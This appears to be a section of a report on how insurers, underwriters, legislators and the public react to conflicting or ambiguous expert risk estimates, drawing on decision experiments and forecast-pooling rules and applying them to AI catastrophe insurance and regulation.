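Actuaries recommend a price, but underwriters decide whether to offer the policy. Kunreuther and colleagues collected 171 questionnaires from underwriters at 43 US insurers and asked for the pure premium on a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, so the expected loss was $10,000. The cause was an earthquake, a leaking underground storage tank or a peril with no name. Kunreuther, Meszaros and colleagues (1995), in *Ambiguity and underwriter decision processes*, later gave this survey an article of its own. The 1993 figures imply these average premiums:

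| Peril | Probability and loss both known | Experts disagree on the probability | Size of the loss uncertain | Both in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
| Earthquake | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Leaking tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

Underwriters charged 54% more for the tank and the unnamed peril, and 19% more for the earthquake, when only the probability was in doubt. They already charged well over $10,000 when nothing was in doubt, perhaps because they were thinking about their company's other policies.

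Actuaries and underwriters both raise the price for ambiguity, so a customer may pay for the same ambiguity twice. If an actuary adds 25% and an underwriter who doesn't know this adds another 54%, the price rises by 93%. Kunreuther and colleagues suggested that actuaries tell underwriters what they have already added, which would cost an insurer almost nothing.

The same team surveyed reinsurers about losses with a 0.5% chance. Only 123 of the 1,390 people they wrote to gave valid answers. Disagreement raised prices by 26% for an earthquake, 50% for the unnamed peril and 69% for a defective product. When everyone agreed on the unnamed peril, the reinsurers' average answer implied a price below the expected loss, so some may have misread the question.

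Because so few had replied, the researchers also interviewed reinsurers, and the preliminary results of those interviews may be more useful than the prices. Reinsurers said they would probably still cover a risk that was unfamiliar or that experts disagreed about, though perhaps at a higher price. They tended to refuse at any price when they suspected they had not been told something important, or when they could not judge how good their information was. They had reason to be wary, since customers who know they are high-risk are the keenest to buy insurance.

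An AI developer usually knows far more about its model than a reinsurer does. If today's reinsurers think like those of 1993, a refusal to cover AI may have more to do with what developers don't disclose than with disagreement among forecasters. Better disclosure would then do more than expert agreement to bring reinsurers back.

### Clashing advisers and vague ones

These surveys can't show whether the professionals were reacting to disagreement itself. For example, one sentence on the underwriters' form mentioned both "wide disagreement" about the probability and a high degree of uncertainty among the experts.

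In 1999 the psychologist Michael Smithson separated the effect of conflicting advice from that of vague advice and found that people were averse to the conflict. His explanation was that people trust advisers less when they contradict each other than when they agree on something vague.

In 2007, Laure Cabantous, who later co-wrote the 2011 study of insurers, published results from 78 members of the French Institute of Actuaries. They charged more to insure losses of ambiguous probability than losses of known probability, and more still when the ambiguity came from conflicting estimates than from imprecise ones.

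Cabantous and colleagues then ran a similar test in the United States in 2008 with 80 insurance professionals. About two-thirds were actuaries and only three were underwriters. Each respondent imagined insuring the 1,000 houses of the earlier example, at $100,000 a claim. Two modelling firms the company usually worked with had estimated the yearly chance of damage. The firms either agreed on 1%, agreed on a range from 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one confident of 0.5% and the other of 2%.

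The damage came from fire, flood or a hurricane, which made nine scenarios in all. Each respondent priced three of them, so that they met each hazard once and each kind of uncertainty once. For a one-year contract, they gave these minimum premiums:

| | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, mean | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood, mean | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
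| Hurricane, mean | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three, mean | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |
| All three, median | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,925 |

The means are geometric, which limits the influence of a few very high answers. Ambiguity raised the price by 25% when the firms shared a range and by 30% when they disagreed, and neither increase is plausibly due to chance. The difference between the two was only 4.5%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). The American insurers were clearly averse to ambiguity, but the experiment does not confirm the French finding that insurers are also averse to conflict.

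For fire, prices were 8.3% lower when experts disagreed than when they agreed on a range. Cabantous and colleagues count this difference as statistically significant, but only barely (p = 0.049), and it would not survive a correction for testing three hazards. The 20-year contracts showed a larger gap in the same direction. When experts disagreed, prices were 8.5% higher for floods and 13.9% higher for hurricanes, but neither difference was significant.

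Cabantous and colleagues suggest the reason is that insurers see floods and hurricanes as potential catastrophes with poor data, and house fires as routine losses with good data. That may be right, but the table also shows that the clash raised the mean price by about 30% for each of the three hazards, compared with an agreed 1%. The increase for the shared range varied from 13% for hurricanes to 42% for fire. So the insurers were harsher on vagueness about fires, not more lenient on disagreement about them, perhaps because they thought modelling firms ought to be able to give a figure.

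Forty-one of the 80 charged more in both ambiguous scenarios than in the one with an agreed 1% estimate, 16 charged more in only one, and 23 in neither. These counts are imprecise because each person priced a different hazard in each scenario.

### Whom insurers blame

Cabantous and colleagues also tested Smithson's explanation by asking the insurers what they thought of the two modelling firms and of the task. The table shows the share who agreed with each statement.

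| | Both firms are competent: firms agree on 1% | Both firms are competent: firms clash | At least one did poor work: firms agree on 1% | At least one did poor work: firms clash | The task is very difficult: firms agree on 1% | The task is very difficult: firms share a range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 100% | 60% | 15% | 44% | 38% | 69% |
| Flood | 88% | 76% | 4% | 17% | 8% | 85% |
| Hurricane | 66% | 69% | 21% | 19% | 83% | 92% |

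For fire, the answers are what Smithson would have expected. When the firms disagreed, many insurers blamed the firms, and when the firms gave the same range, many more blamed the difficulty of the task. The pattern for floods was similar, but only the difference in answers about difficulty was too large to put down to chance. For hurricanes, disagreement made almost no difference to what the insurers thought of the firms.

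The insurers seem to have judged the firms against what they expected to hear. For fires, 72% found conflicting estimates unusual. For hurricanes, 46% did, while 52% found it unusual for both firms to estimate exactly 1%. People blame experts for disagreeing when they believe the right answer can be found.

This fits poorly with the credibility explanation of prices. If distrust of the advisers drove premiums up, conflicting estimates should have raised premiums most, relative to a shared range, for the hazard where they most damaged the firms' reputation. That hazard was fire, the only one for which insurers charged less for conflicting estimates than for a shared range. One possible reason is that an insurer with its own records of house fires can decide that the firm saying 2% is wrong and ignore it, but it can't single out a firm to ignore when both give the same range. Distrust can therefore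 lower a price as well as raise it, depending on which adviser the insurer stops trusting.

Forecasts of AI disasters are much more like hurricane forecasts than fire forecasts, because insurers have few AI claims and no reason to expect forecasters to agree. An underwriter is therefore unlikely to think less of AI forecasters merely because they disagree. That could change for AI losses on which data accumulate, such as errors by customer-service chatbots, and the underwriter may start asking which modellers got it wrong.

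### How much of the increase is arithmetic

The insurers who heard 1% from both firms could calculate an expected loss of $1,000 per house. Those who heard 0.5% from one firm and 2% from the other had no single expected loss, so how much they overcharged depends on the figure used for comparison.

Cabantous and colleagues chose 1% for the agreed estimate because it is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%. Anything insurers charge above their price for an agreed 1% then looks like a reaction to ambiguity. But an insurer that thinks the two firms are equally likely to be right should use the arithmetic mean, 1.25%, which makes the expected loss $1,250 per house. At a price of $1,000, it would make an average of $500 per house if the optimistic firm were right and lose $1,000 if the pessimistic firm were. It would expect to break even only if it thought the pessimistic firm had a one-in-three chance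 of being right.

The next table compares the premiums with the arithmetic benchmark. The ratios are calculated from the published averages and do not appear in the paper.

| | Both say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | 0.5% against 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss at the arithmetic mean | $1,000 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| Mean premium | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |
| Mean premium ÷ expected loss | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
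| Median premium | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,925 |
| Median premium ÷ expected loss | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.54 |

When the means are compared, most of the effect of ambiguity disappears. The insurers charged 28% more than the expected loss when the firms agreed on 1%, 28% more when they gave the same range, and 33% more when they disagreed. If the insurers were adding a fixed percentage, as many of the actuaries did in 1992, the higher prices came almost entirely from the higher expected loss.

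The medians suggest the opposite. The median insurer charged exactly the expected loss when the firms agreed, but $1,925 when they disagreed, close to the $2,000 expected loss on the pessimistic firm's estimate alone. For floods, the median under disagreement was exactly $2,000. An insurer that charges $1,925 with no other margin is acting as if the pessimistic firm were 95% likely to be right, though nothing in the scenario suggested that this firm was better.

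The two averages differ because the insurers' answers were spread unevenly. When the experts agreed on 1%, at least half of the insurers charged no more than the expected loss, but a minority charged much more and raised the mean. When the experts disagreed, a large group probably priced for the worse estimate while the others charged less.

Some respondents may also have included the cost of holding extra capital, since the question told them to leave out only administrative costs. But if the 1,000 houses suffer damage independently, that cost and the higher expected loss together could justify only about $380 more per house than when the experts agree on 1%. The mean premium rose by $387 and the median by $925, so for house fires the average increase was about right, but the typical insurer overreacted. Floods and hurricanes damage many houses at once, so the capital cost would be higher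 and it would be less clear that the typical insurer overreacted.

The accepted manuscript makes a mistake in its comparison with the arithmetic mean. It calculates the insurers' margin on ambiguous premiums by subtracting $1,125, but the expected loss at 1.25% is $1,250. The manuscript reports average margins of $632 when the experts agree on 1%, $982 when they give the same range and $948 when their estimates clash. Subtracting $1,250 lowers the last two to $857 and $823. Ambiguity still adds about $200 to the margin, but the statistical evidence for this is probably weaker than the manuscript's tests suggest.

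These margins come from ordinary averages, and adding back what the manuscript subtracted gives average premiums of $1,632, $2,107 and $2,073. By this measure, insurers charged slightly less when experts gave conflicting estimates than when they gave the same range. So whether insurers charged more for conflict than for imprecision depends on the type of average, which is another reason not to rely much on the difference.

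### Bets with real money

Respondents in these surveys lost nothing by giving a careless answer, but Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti (2023), in *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, ran an experiment with real money at stake. They recruited 84 risk professionals at the International Congress of Actuaries in Berlin in 2018, and 125 students in Italy for comparison. Participants bet on the colour of a card, and a correct guess won €200 for professionals or €20 for students. One in ten professionals, and every student, received the result of one of their choices in cash.

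Despite years of training in probability, the professionals were as averse to ambiguity as the students. Both groups valued a bet on a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards 19% below a bet on a deck that was half red and half black.

Another pair of decks was closer to the situation of an insurer with two advisers. Each deck was either 25% red or 75% red, as if each adviser had given one of those figures. For one deck, participants knew that the two possibilities were equally likely, so the chance of winning was 50%. The professionals valued this bet almost as highly as the plain half-and-half deck, while the students marked it down by 14%. For the other deck, nobody knew how likely each possibility was, and the professionals marked it down by about 11%.

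The actuaries had no difficulty with the calculation, but they disliked not knowing which model to believe. Aydogan and colleagues conclude that skilled people avoid ambiguity because they prefer known odds, not because they can't cope with complicated ones. If they are right, better mathematical training is unlikely to remove the preference, whether or not it is sensible. The experiment is also a limited guide to insurance because the professionals were betting on gains at even odds, while underwriters worry about losses at long odds, where Hogarth's model predicts a stronger effect.

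Prices in a real market are harder to interpret. In American product liability insurance between 1980 and 1984, ambiguity tended to lower the standard rates that insurers started from, possibly because the people who set them left out very large claims as unrepresentative. But it tended to raise the prices of individual policies, especially for bodily injury, perhaps because insurers added a margin for doubt at that stage.

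### Applying the results to AI

In Cabantous and colleagues' experiment, the higher estimate was four times the lower. The gap is smaller for the AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, where the superforecasters' yearly rate is 2.8 times the public's and 1.2 times the experts'. The experiments therefore cover the kind of disagreement an underwriter of ordinary AI losses would meet, and they suggest a surcharge of perhaps a quarter to a half, some of it justified.

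We can learn little from these results about the largest disasters. For estimates of 20% and 0.12%, the arithmetic mean is 10% and the geometric mean is 1.5%. Someone who acted on a figure of 5% would be overreacting if the geometric mean is the right benchmark, and complacent if the arithmetic mean is. In the experiment, the two benchmarks differed by only a quarter, yet the choice between them determined whether the insurers had overreacted on average. No one has asked professional insurers to price a loss on which the estimates differ by a factor of more than 100.

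The oldest experiment with a full set of prices, on warranties for computers with a shared flaw, is probably the one that most resembles AI insurance. Many companies now build on the same few AI models, so a fault in one model could affect all the companies using it at once. In the 1992 experiment, disagreement combined with correlated losses produced the highest prices relative to expected loss and nearly all the refusals. If the median actuary's ninefold increase carried over to AI, few customers would buy the cover. But that figure came from about 20 people, and by Hogarth and Kunreuther's own measure, disagreement about a shared flaw raised prices by about 30% to 200%, depending on the version of the question.

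How confidently experts state their estimates may also affect what insurers charge. Baillon et al. (2012) found that people give extra weight to advisers who express certainty. Both firms in the 2011 experiment were equally confident, but AI forecasters differ in confidence. Someone who says 99%, or effectively zero, sounds more certain than a forecaster who gives a range, and may influence an underwriter more than their track record justifies.

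Individuals' answers also may not predict what companies do. More than three-quarters of the 2011 respondents had been in their jobs for five years or less. They answered alone in about 15 minutes, whereas a real price passes through actuaries, underwriters, reinsurers and regulators, and competitors may undercut it. Competition could remove an excessive margin, but the people who handle the price could just as easily add to it.

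The experiments provide the weakest evidence on freezing, because the researchers asked for a price and nearly everyone gave one. Participants could not exclude the loss, limit the payout or wait a year for better data, which are the choices an underwriter faces with AI. The only signs of freezing were six actuaries who refused to give a price without being offered that option, and reinsurers who said they would decline when they suspected missing information. Neither group said what would change their minds.

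## How officials and the public respond to disagreement

Expert disagreement can affect what legislators and voters believe and which policies they support, whereas underwriters can respond to uncertainty by charging more. Most experiments on how officials and the public respond concern pollution or climate change. Nobody seems to have published one in which officials see conflicting estimates of AI risk. The nearest study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard. Conclusions about AI therefore have to come from how people react to other dangers.

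### Overreaction

In Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991), *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, 646 shoppers at a mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, imagined having to move to one of two areas that differed only in the risk of a disease caused by pollution. Two studies had measured the risk in Area A, and in one version they put it at 110 and 240 cases of nerve disease per million people. Area B had a single, certain figure, which a computer program changed until the shopper found the two areas equally attractive. A shopper who averaged the two studies would settle on 175.

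| What shoppers read about Area A | Shoppers | Average answer | Implied weight on the worse study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110, then 240 | 58 | 191 | 62% |
| 240, then 110 | 29 | 170 | 46% |
| 110, then a later study finding 240 | 94 | 197 | 67% |
| 240, then a later study finding 110 | 74 | 159 | 38% |

The implied weight, calculated here, is how far the average answer lies from 110 toward 240, as a fraction of the whole distance. Most shoppers stayed near the midpoint, and the median answer was between 175 and 185 in all four versions. The averages moved because a minority picked one study and ignored the other. In the first version, 13 of the 58 shoppers answered exactly 240.

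Shoppers mostly gave too much weight to whichever study they read last, so the first and third rows alone would wrongly suggest that people panic when studies disagree. Averaged over the two orders, shoppers gave the worse study a weight of 54% without dates and 53% with them, only a slight lean towards alarm. Preferring a newer study is often sensible, but in the versions without dates the shoppers had no reason to think either study was newer. A legislator who hears a sceptic and then a worried expert may therefore leave a hearing more alarmed than one who hears them in the opposite order.

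A later survey by the same researchers more closely resembles the dispute over AI, because the conflicting figures sometimes came from scientists with different interests. In *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence* (1999), adults compared an area with a known risk of cancer from air pollution with an area where two sets of scientists gave different figures. Either both sets worked for the government, both worked for the polluting industry, or one worked for each. Respondents gave extra weight to the higher figure whichever side it came from, especially when the experts disagreed. Smokers were more likely to average the two figures.

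Respondents leaned towards the higher figure whether it came from government or industry. A polluter has a motive to play down the danger, so it would be reasonable to trust a high government figure over a low industry one, but that can't explain the preference when industry gave the higher figure.

Viscusi inferred people's beliefs from their choices between areas. Let S be the chance of cancer that a person believes they would face in the uncertain area, R the known chance at which they find the areas equally attractive, U the value of being healthy and V the value of having cancer. Then

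(1 − S)U + SV = (1 − R)U + RV

and so R = S, however bad the person thinks cancer is. But the equation assumes that people care only about expected outcomes. Someone who believes the risk is 175 per million, and who also dislikes not knowing, might accept a certain risk of 190 to escape the doubt. The survey would record that person as believing 190. The method can't separate an exaggerated belief from the ambiguity aversion of Ellsberg's players, and only the exaggerated belief is clearly a mistake.

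People also seem willing to pay for protection against a danger they aren't sure they face. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, asked Americans what they would pay each year to remove contaminants from their drinking water. For the weedkiller atrazine, the average was $229 among people who thought it put them at risk, $83 among those who thought it did not, and $168 among those who were unsure. The unsure group would pay as if they saw a 58% chance of being at risk. For a chemical in plastic bottles, the same calculation gives 79%. Viscusi and colleagues regard these sums as far too high, since they would make sense only if each contaminant killed about as many Americans a year as all workplace injuries combined.

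None of those respondents had to pay, and they faced uncertainty about their own exposure rather than disagreement between experts. The researchers also found that people offered less to remove traces of medicines from water after the story had been in the news for longer, and they suggest that familiarity calms people down. But the earlier interviews took place in May and August 2008 and the later ones between December 2008 and October 2009, during a financial crisis, so households may have had less to spend.

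Regulators may also favor the higher estimate out of habit. Nichols and Zeckhauser write in *The Perils of Prudence* that most agencies with estimates of 1 cancer per 100,000 people and 1 per 10,000 would use the higher, even if it were much less likely to be accurate. This is their description of regulators' practice, not an experimental result. If a million people face the danger and the lower estimate is 90% likely to be right, the expected number of cancers is 19, so an agency that plans for 100 overstates it about fivefold. That may still be defensible if underestimating the danger would be much worse than overestimating it, but the agency would have to show that.

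### Discounting

When experts disagree, people can also fall back on what they already thought. Cameron (2002), in *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information*, tested this with 608 college students. The students estimated the average local temperature in 2011–2020, saw forecasts attributed to government scientists and to environmental groups, and then estimated it again. Cameron varied the forecasts at random, so the two sources nearly agreed for some students and were far apart for others.

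The students' new estimates were roughly weighted averages of their old opinion and the two forecasts. The further apart the forecasts were, the more weight the students gave to their old opinion. In Cameron's model, that weight is

w = (1 + κd) / (1 + κd + g + e)

where d is the gap between the two forecasts, κ measures how strongly the gap matters, and g and e measure the influence of the government scientists and the environmental groups.

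Suppose a legislator thinks the chance of some AI disaster is 1% and trusts each of two experts as much as their own opinion (g = e = 1). If both experts say 12%, the legislator moves to 8.3%. If one says 2% and the other 22%, the average is still 12%. But if that gap is wide enough to make κd equal to 1, the legislator gives half the weight to their own 1% and ends at 6.5%.

Some of that shift may be justified. Two forecasters who contradict each other can't both be as reliable as they seem, so each deserves less weight than if they agreed. But the disagreement doesn't make the legislator's own opinion any more reliable, and if that opinion is based only on a general impression of technology, it is a poor substitute.

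Cameron found no sign of "alarmist learning", defined narrowly as giving outside forecasts a total weight above 100%. People could stay within that limit and still lean towards the worse of two forecasts, so the result contradicts the pollution surveys less directly than it first appears to.

The best evidence from officials comes from the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris, where Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) interviewed 217 people from more than 100 countries for *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*. About half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegations, and the rest were others involved in climate policy.

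Each respondent gave the probability that warming by 2100 would be below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or above 4°C if countries kept their pledges. The median probability for staying below 2°C was 8%, though the conference later adopted a goal of staying well below 2°C. The interviewers then described one path of future emissions, showed what 30 climate models predicted for it, and asked for the four probabilities again based on those predictions.

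About 19% of the respondents adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, and 18% did not change their answers. Most of the others moved a little towards the forecast. On the researchers' measure, the average distance between a respondent's probabilities and the models' fell from 0.41 to 0.32 after they saw the forecast. Bosetti and colleagues repeated the exercise with business students who had prepared for months to play negotiators in a simulation. The students started from similar opinions but moved closer to the forecast than the first group did.

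Bosetti and colleagues argue that anyone without special knowledge of climate models should have adopted the forecast, but they acknowledge that respondents may have answered a different question. A negotiator who expected emissions to fall faster than on the path described might have kept predicting less warming without distrusting the models. The experiment also didn't include a version in which the models agreed, so it can't show that disagreement caused the resistance. The probabilities were rough, since only 18% of respondents gave four figures that added up to 100%.

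The way the interviewers presented the disagreement made some difference. One group saw only the average forecast and the range covering 90% of the models. Another also saw the outlying models as dots, and a third saw a dot for every model. Seeing every model made a respondent's answer for a given temperature range roughly 12 to 19 percentage points more likely to move closer to the forecast. Showing only the outliers had no such effect. The effect of showing every model was not statistically significant when the researchers combined all four temperature ranges into one measure, and it did not appear among the business students.

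The officials who saw the most detail about how models differ may have used the models more, whereas Cameron's students used the forecasts less when the forecasts were further apart. One possible reason is that a plot of thirty models shows where most of them cluster, while two clashing forecasts have no cluster. If so, a legislator would learn more from seeing every forecaster's estimate of AI risk than from hearing one sceptic and one pessimist. The format of the 2023 project on AI forecasts is close to the worst for this purpose, because it presents two groups, at 20% and 0.12%, and leaves out everyone in between.

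Changing people's beliefs doesn't necessarily change their support for a law. *Support for Climate Policy and Societal Action Are Linked to Perceptions About Scientific Agreement* (Ding, Maibach and colleagues, 2011) found that Americans who thought climate scientists disagreed were less sure that the planet was warming and less supportive of climate policy. The survey can't show whether perceived disagreement lowered support, since people who dislike regulation may prefer to think the science is unsettled. *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) tested this in an experiment with about 1,000 Americans and found that even modest dissent among scientists reduced support for environmental measures.

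These results apply only partly to AI. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are warming the planet, so people who withhold support because they think scientists disagree are wrong about the facts. People who say that AI experts disagree about extinction are right, and are mistaken only if they conclude from the disagreement that the danger is negligible.

### Freezing

In a classic experiment on putting off a choice, described in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a difficult exam and been offered a very cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer expired the next day. Students could buy the holiday, turn it down, or pay $5 to hold the price for one more day. When they imagined that they had passed, 54% bought the holiday, and when they imagined that they had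 failed, 57% did. But when they would not learn the result for two days, after the offer had expired, only 32% bought it and 61% paid to hold the price.

Most of the students would have bought the holiday whether they passed or failed, so they were paying for information that would not have changed their decision. Tversky and Shafir thought the students lacked a clear reason to go because they didn't yet know whether the holiday would be a celebration or a consolation.

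A legislator can make the same mistake by delaying a vote on a safety rule while deciding whether to believe the sceptics or the pessimists about AI, even when the answer would not change the vote. Some rules, like the $100 million rule in the earlier example, are worth their cost whichever side is right. Legislators can support such a rule as cheap insurance if they believe the sceptics, or as urgent protection if they believe the pessimists.

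Conflict between the options themselves has a similar effect. In *Choice Under Conflict* (1992), Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine a one-day sale of CD players. When the shop had one popular model at a bargain price, 34% chose to wait and learn more. That rose to 46% when the shop also had a better model at a higher bargain price. Legislators with two plausible AI bills might stall for the same reason, though a study of students imagining a purchase is weak evidence of how legislators behave.

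Waiting is sometimes the best choice, and so is acting in order to learn. Viscusi and colleagues pointed out in 1991 that a gambler choosing between a slot machine with known odds and one with unknown odds should sometimes try the unknown one, because they can keep playing it if it pays well and switch back if it doesn't. A temporary rule on AI testing is a similar gamble when its effects are uncertain and the legislature can repeal it. The argument fails for an AI catastrophe because no one could switch back afterwards.

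The evidence from officials is about ambiguity aversion, which differs from freezing but might lead to it. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti (2020) tested 80 people from 49 countries at the Paris conference, 43 of them negotiators. Participants chose a colour, red or black, then chose which of two urns to bet on or said they had no preference. A correct bet was worth €50, though only one participant in 50 would play for real money.

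Berger and Bosetti paired an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls with each of three others. A fair coin toss decided whether the coin urn held only red balls or only black ones. For the experts' urn, one expert said that all the balls were red and another said that all were black. Participants read that both experts were experienced and had excellent track records. The unknown urn held 100 balls in an undisclosed mix, as in Ellsberg's original experiment.

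| Alternative to the 50–50 urn | Preferred the 50–50 urn | Didn't mind | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin urn | 30% | 51% | 19% |
| Experts' urn | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| Unknown urn | 58% | 28% | 15% |

The coin urn gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, so a participant who avoids it has probably misjudged the odds. Berger and Bosetti used this to check whether ambiguity aversion is only a mistake in calculating probabilities. Of the 41 participants who treated the coin urn and the 50–50 urn as equally good, 22 still preferred the 50–50 urn to the unknown one. Because these participants had handled the probabilities correctly, Berger and Bosetti call the aversion a preference and not an error. The result was clearer among 189 students, of whom 71% treated the coin urn correctly and 70% avoided the unknown urn.

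The argument is weaker for the negotiators, the officials who matter most. Of the 43 negotiators, 30 either avoided or preferred the unknown urn, and only seven of those 30 had treated the coin urn as a 50% bet. The experiment can't rule out that the other 23 were confused by two-stage uncertainty. Non-negotiators and people from richer countries did much better on the coin urn but were no less averse to ambiguity. That is some reason to think that ambiguity aversion is separate from trouble with the arithmetic, though the experiment can't prove it for each negotiator.

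Participants did not avoid the urn that experts disagreed about any more than the urn they had no information about. Policymakers, at least when betting on colours, seem to dislike conflicting expert opinions about as much as having no information. But Berger and Bosetti never asked them to choose directly between the two urns, and other researchers have found the strongest aversion to conflict in direct choices.

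Ambiguity aversion can lead an official either to act or to hold back. Berger and Bosetti cite climate models in which it justifies deeper cuts in emissions when experts disagree about the chance of a catastrophe, because the cuts reduce exposure to the danger. With AI, a legislator may see the effects of a new law as the unknown, especially if companies warn that it will drive research abroad, and ambiguity aversion would then favour keeping existing law unchanged. Two legislators with the same attitude to uncertainty could therefore vote in opposite ways because they disagree about which option is more uncertain.

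### What decides the response

Starting opinions matter a great deal, since both Cameron's students and the Paris respondents held on to theirs. These opinions can be far apart. Before the Harvard event, the average attendee put the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 50.5%. On a similar question, AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. That 5% figure would reassure most of the Harvard audience and alarm a legislator who had never taken the danger seriously. Confidence adds to the effect. The Paris respondents were more confident in their first answers than the business students were, and in most of the researchers' analyses the more confident respondents ended up further from the models' forecast.

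Putting the most pessimistic study last in a briefing raises alarm, and showing where most estimates cluster may reduce resistance. An adviser to a legislature can easily control both by changing the order in which witnesses speak and showing each estimate with the exact question it answers. Since the format of the advice made no difference to the business students, anyone designing such briefings should test them on officials.

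None of these experiments varied whether respondents would have to answer for their decisions, so the effect of accountability is partly guesswork. Negotiators at the Paris conference ended up further from the models' forecast than other attendees, and Bosetti and colleagues suggest that some may have hesitated to contradict their country's official position. An AI regulator could instead face pressure toward overreaction, because the public may blame an agency for a disaster it failed to prevent but will rarely notice the useful products that an unnecessary rule kept off the market. A legislator whose voters work for AI companies will notice the costs of a rule much sooner than its benefits, which would encourage discounting or delay.

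Insurers are hurt by their own errors, while legislators' errors hurt other people. An insurer that wrongly believes a low estimate pays the claims, and one that wrongly believes a high estimate loses customers to a cheaper rival. Survey respondents lose nothing by being wrong. If legislators wrongly believe a low estimate, the victims of the disaster are harmed, and if they wrongly believe a high one, developers and their customers are. A legislator who rarely hears from one of those groups is likely to give too little weight to the error that would hurt it.

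## Turning conflicting estimates into one loss estimate

An insurer has to charge one price however many experts it consults, and a legislature comparing a regulation's cost with its benefit needs one probability, or at least a narrow range. Pooling produces a single probability by combining several experts' estimates according to a stated rule. The common pooling rules give similar results when experts roughly agree, but very different results when they don't.

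### Three pooling rules

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

For the 20% and 0.12% that the two groups gave in 2023 for an existential catastrophe by 2100, it is 10.06%.

The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability into odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

o = p / (1 − p)

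It then multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), p = o / (1 + o)

A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012. Their product is 0.0003, and its square root is 0.0173, which converts back to a pooled probability of 1.7%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) equivalently describes this rule as averaging the logarithms of the odds, whereas the arithmetic mean averages the probabilities.

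The median is the middle answer, or the midpoint of the middle two, so with only two figures it equals the arithmetic mean. It resists outliers but works poorly when experts split into two camps. The 2023 project had 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts. If their answers didn't overlap, the median of all 22 would fall halfway between the sceptics' highest estimate and the concerned experts' lowest. Adding one person to either camp would move the median to that camp's estimate closest to the other camp.

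The table applies the three rules to that dispute and to the yearly rates that superforecasters, experts and the public estimated for an AI event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

| Rule | Existential catastrophe by 2100 (20% and 0.12%) | Smaller event, per year (4.8%, 3.9% and 1.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.06% | 3.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Median | 10.06% | 3.9% |

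An underwriter pricing the smaller event can choose almost any rule. For the larger one, the choice of rule changes the answer sixfold.

### What speaks for each rule

The correct pooling rule depends on why the experts disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the arithmetic mean is correct when one of several alternatives is true and nobody knows which. Suppose the sceptics and the concerned experts are equally likely to be right about AI, and exactly one group is. The chance of catastrophe is 0.12% if the sceptics are right and 20% if the concerned experts are, so the overall chance is 10.06%.

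The same reasoning suits an insurer, as it did when the two modelling firms disagreed about damage to houses. If a policy pays $100 when the event happens, an insurer that charges $10.06 expects to make $9.94 if the sceptics are right and to lose $9.94 if the concerned group is. It therefore breaks even on average if the two groups are equally likely to be right. At $1.70, it expects to make $1.58 if the sceptics are right and to lose $18.30 if the concerned group is.

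The geometric mean of odds can also give mutually exclusive events probabilities that don't add up to 100%. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Scaling the figures up to 100% would make the probability of the first outcome depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

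A commenter on that post replied with a lottery example. Nine advisers put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the tenth adviser's estimate, even when background knowledge shows that estimate is wrong.

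Low estimates also barely affect the arithmetic mean. If the sceptics had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would have stayed at 10%, while the geometric mean of odds would have fallen from 1.7% to 0.17%. People who give very low figures sometimes know something that others don't, but they may also be overconfident. Because log-odds have no lower limit, a single careless forecaster can pull the geometric mean of odds arbitrarily close to zero.

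The geometric mean of odds has a better record than the arithmetic mean or the median on questions with known answers. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues found that it beat both on forecasts that 1,300 people made about 69 geopolitical questions. Commenters on the forum post pointed to similar results from 847 resolved questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. The geometric mean of odds did slightly better than the median, which did slightly better than the arithmetic mean.

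These results may not carry over to catastrophes. Probably few of those questions involved experts who differed 160-fold about something that has never happened. Satopää and colleagues also got better scores by "extremizing", which means raising the pooled odds to a power above 1 to correct for timid forecasters. A power of 1.5 would cut the 1.7% to 0.23%, but without a record of past AI catastrophes, no one can check whether that is more accurate.

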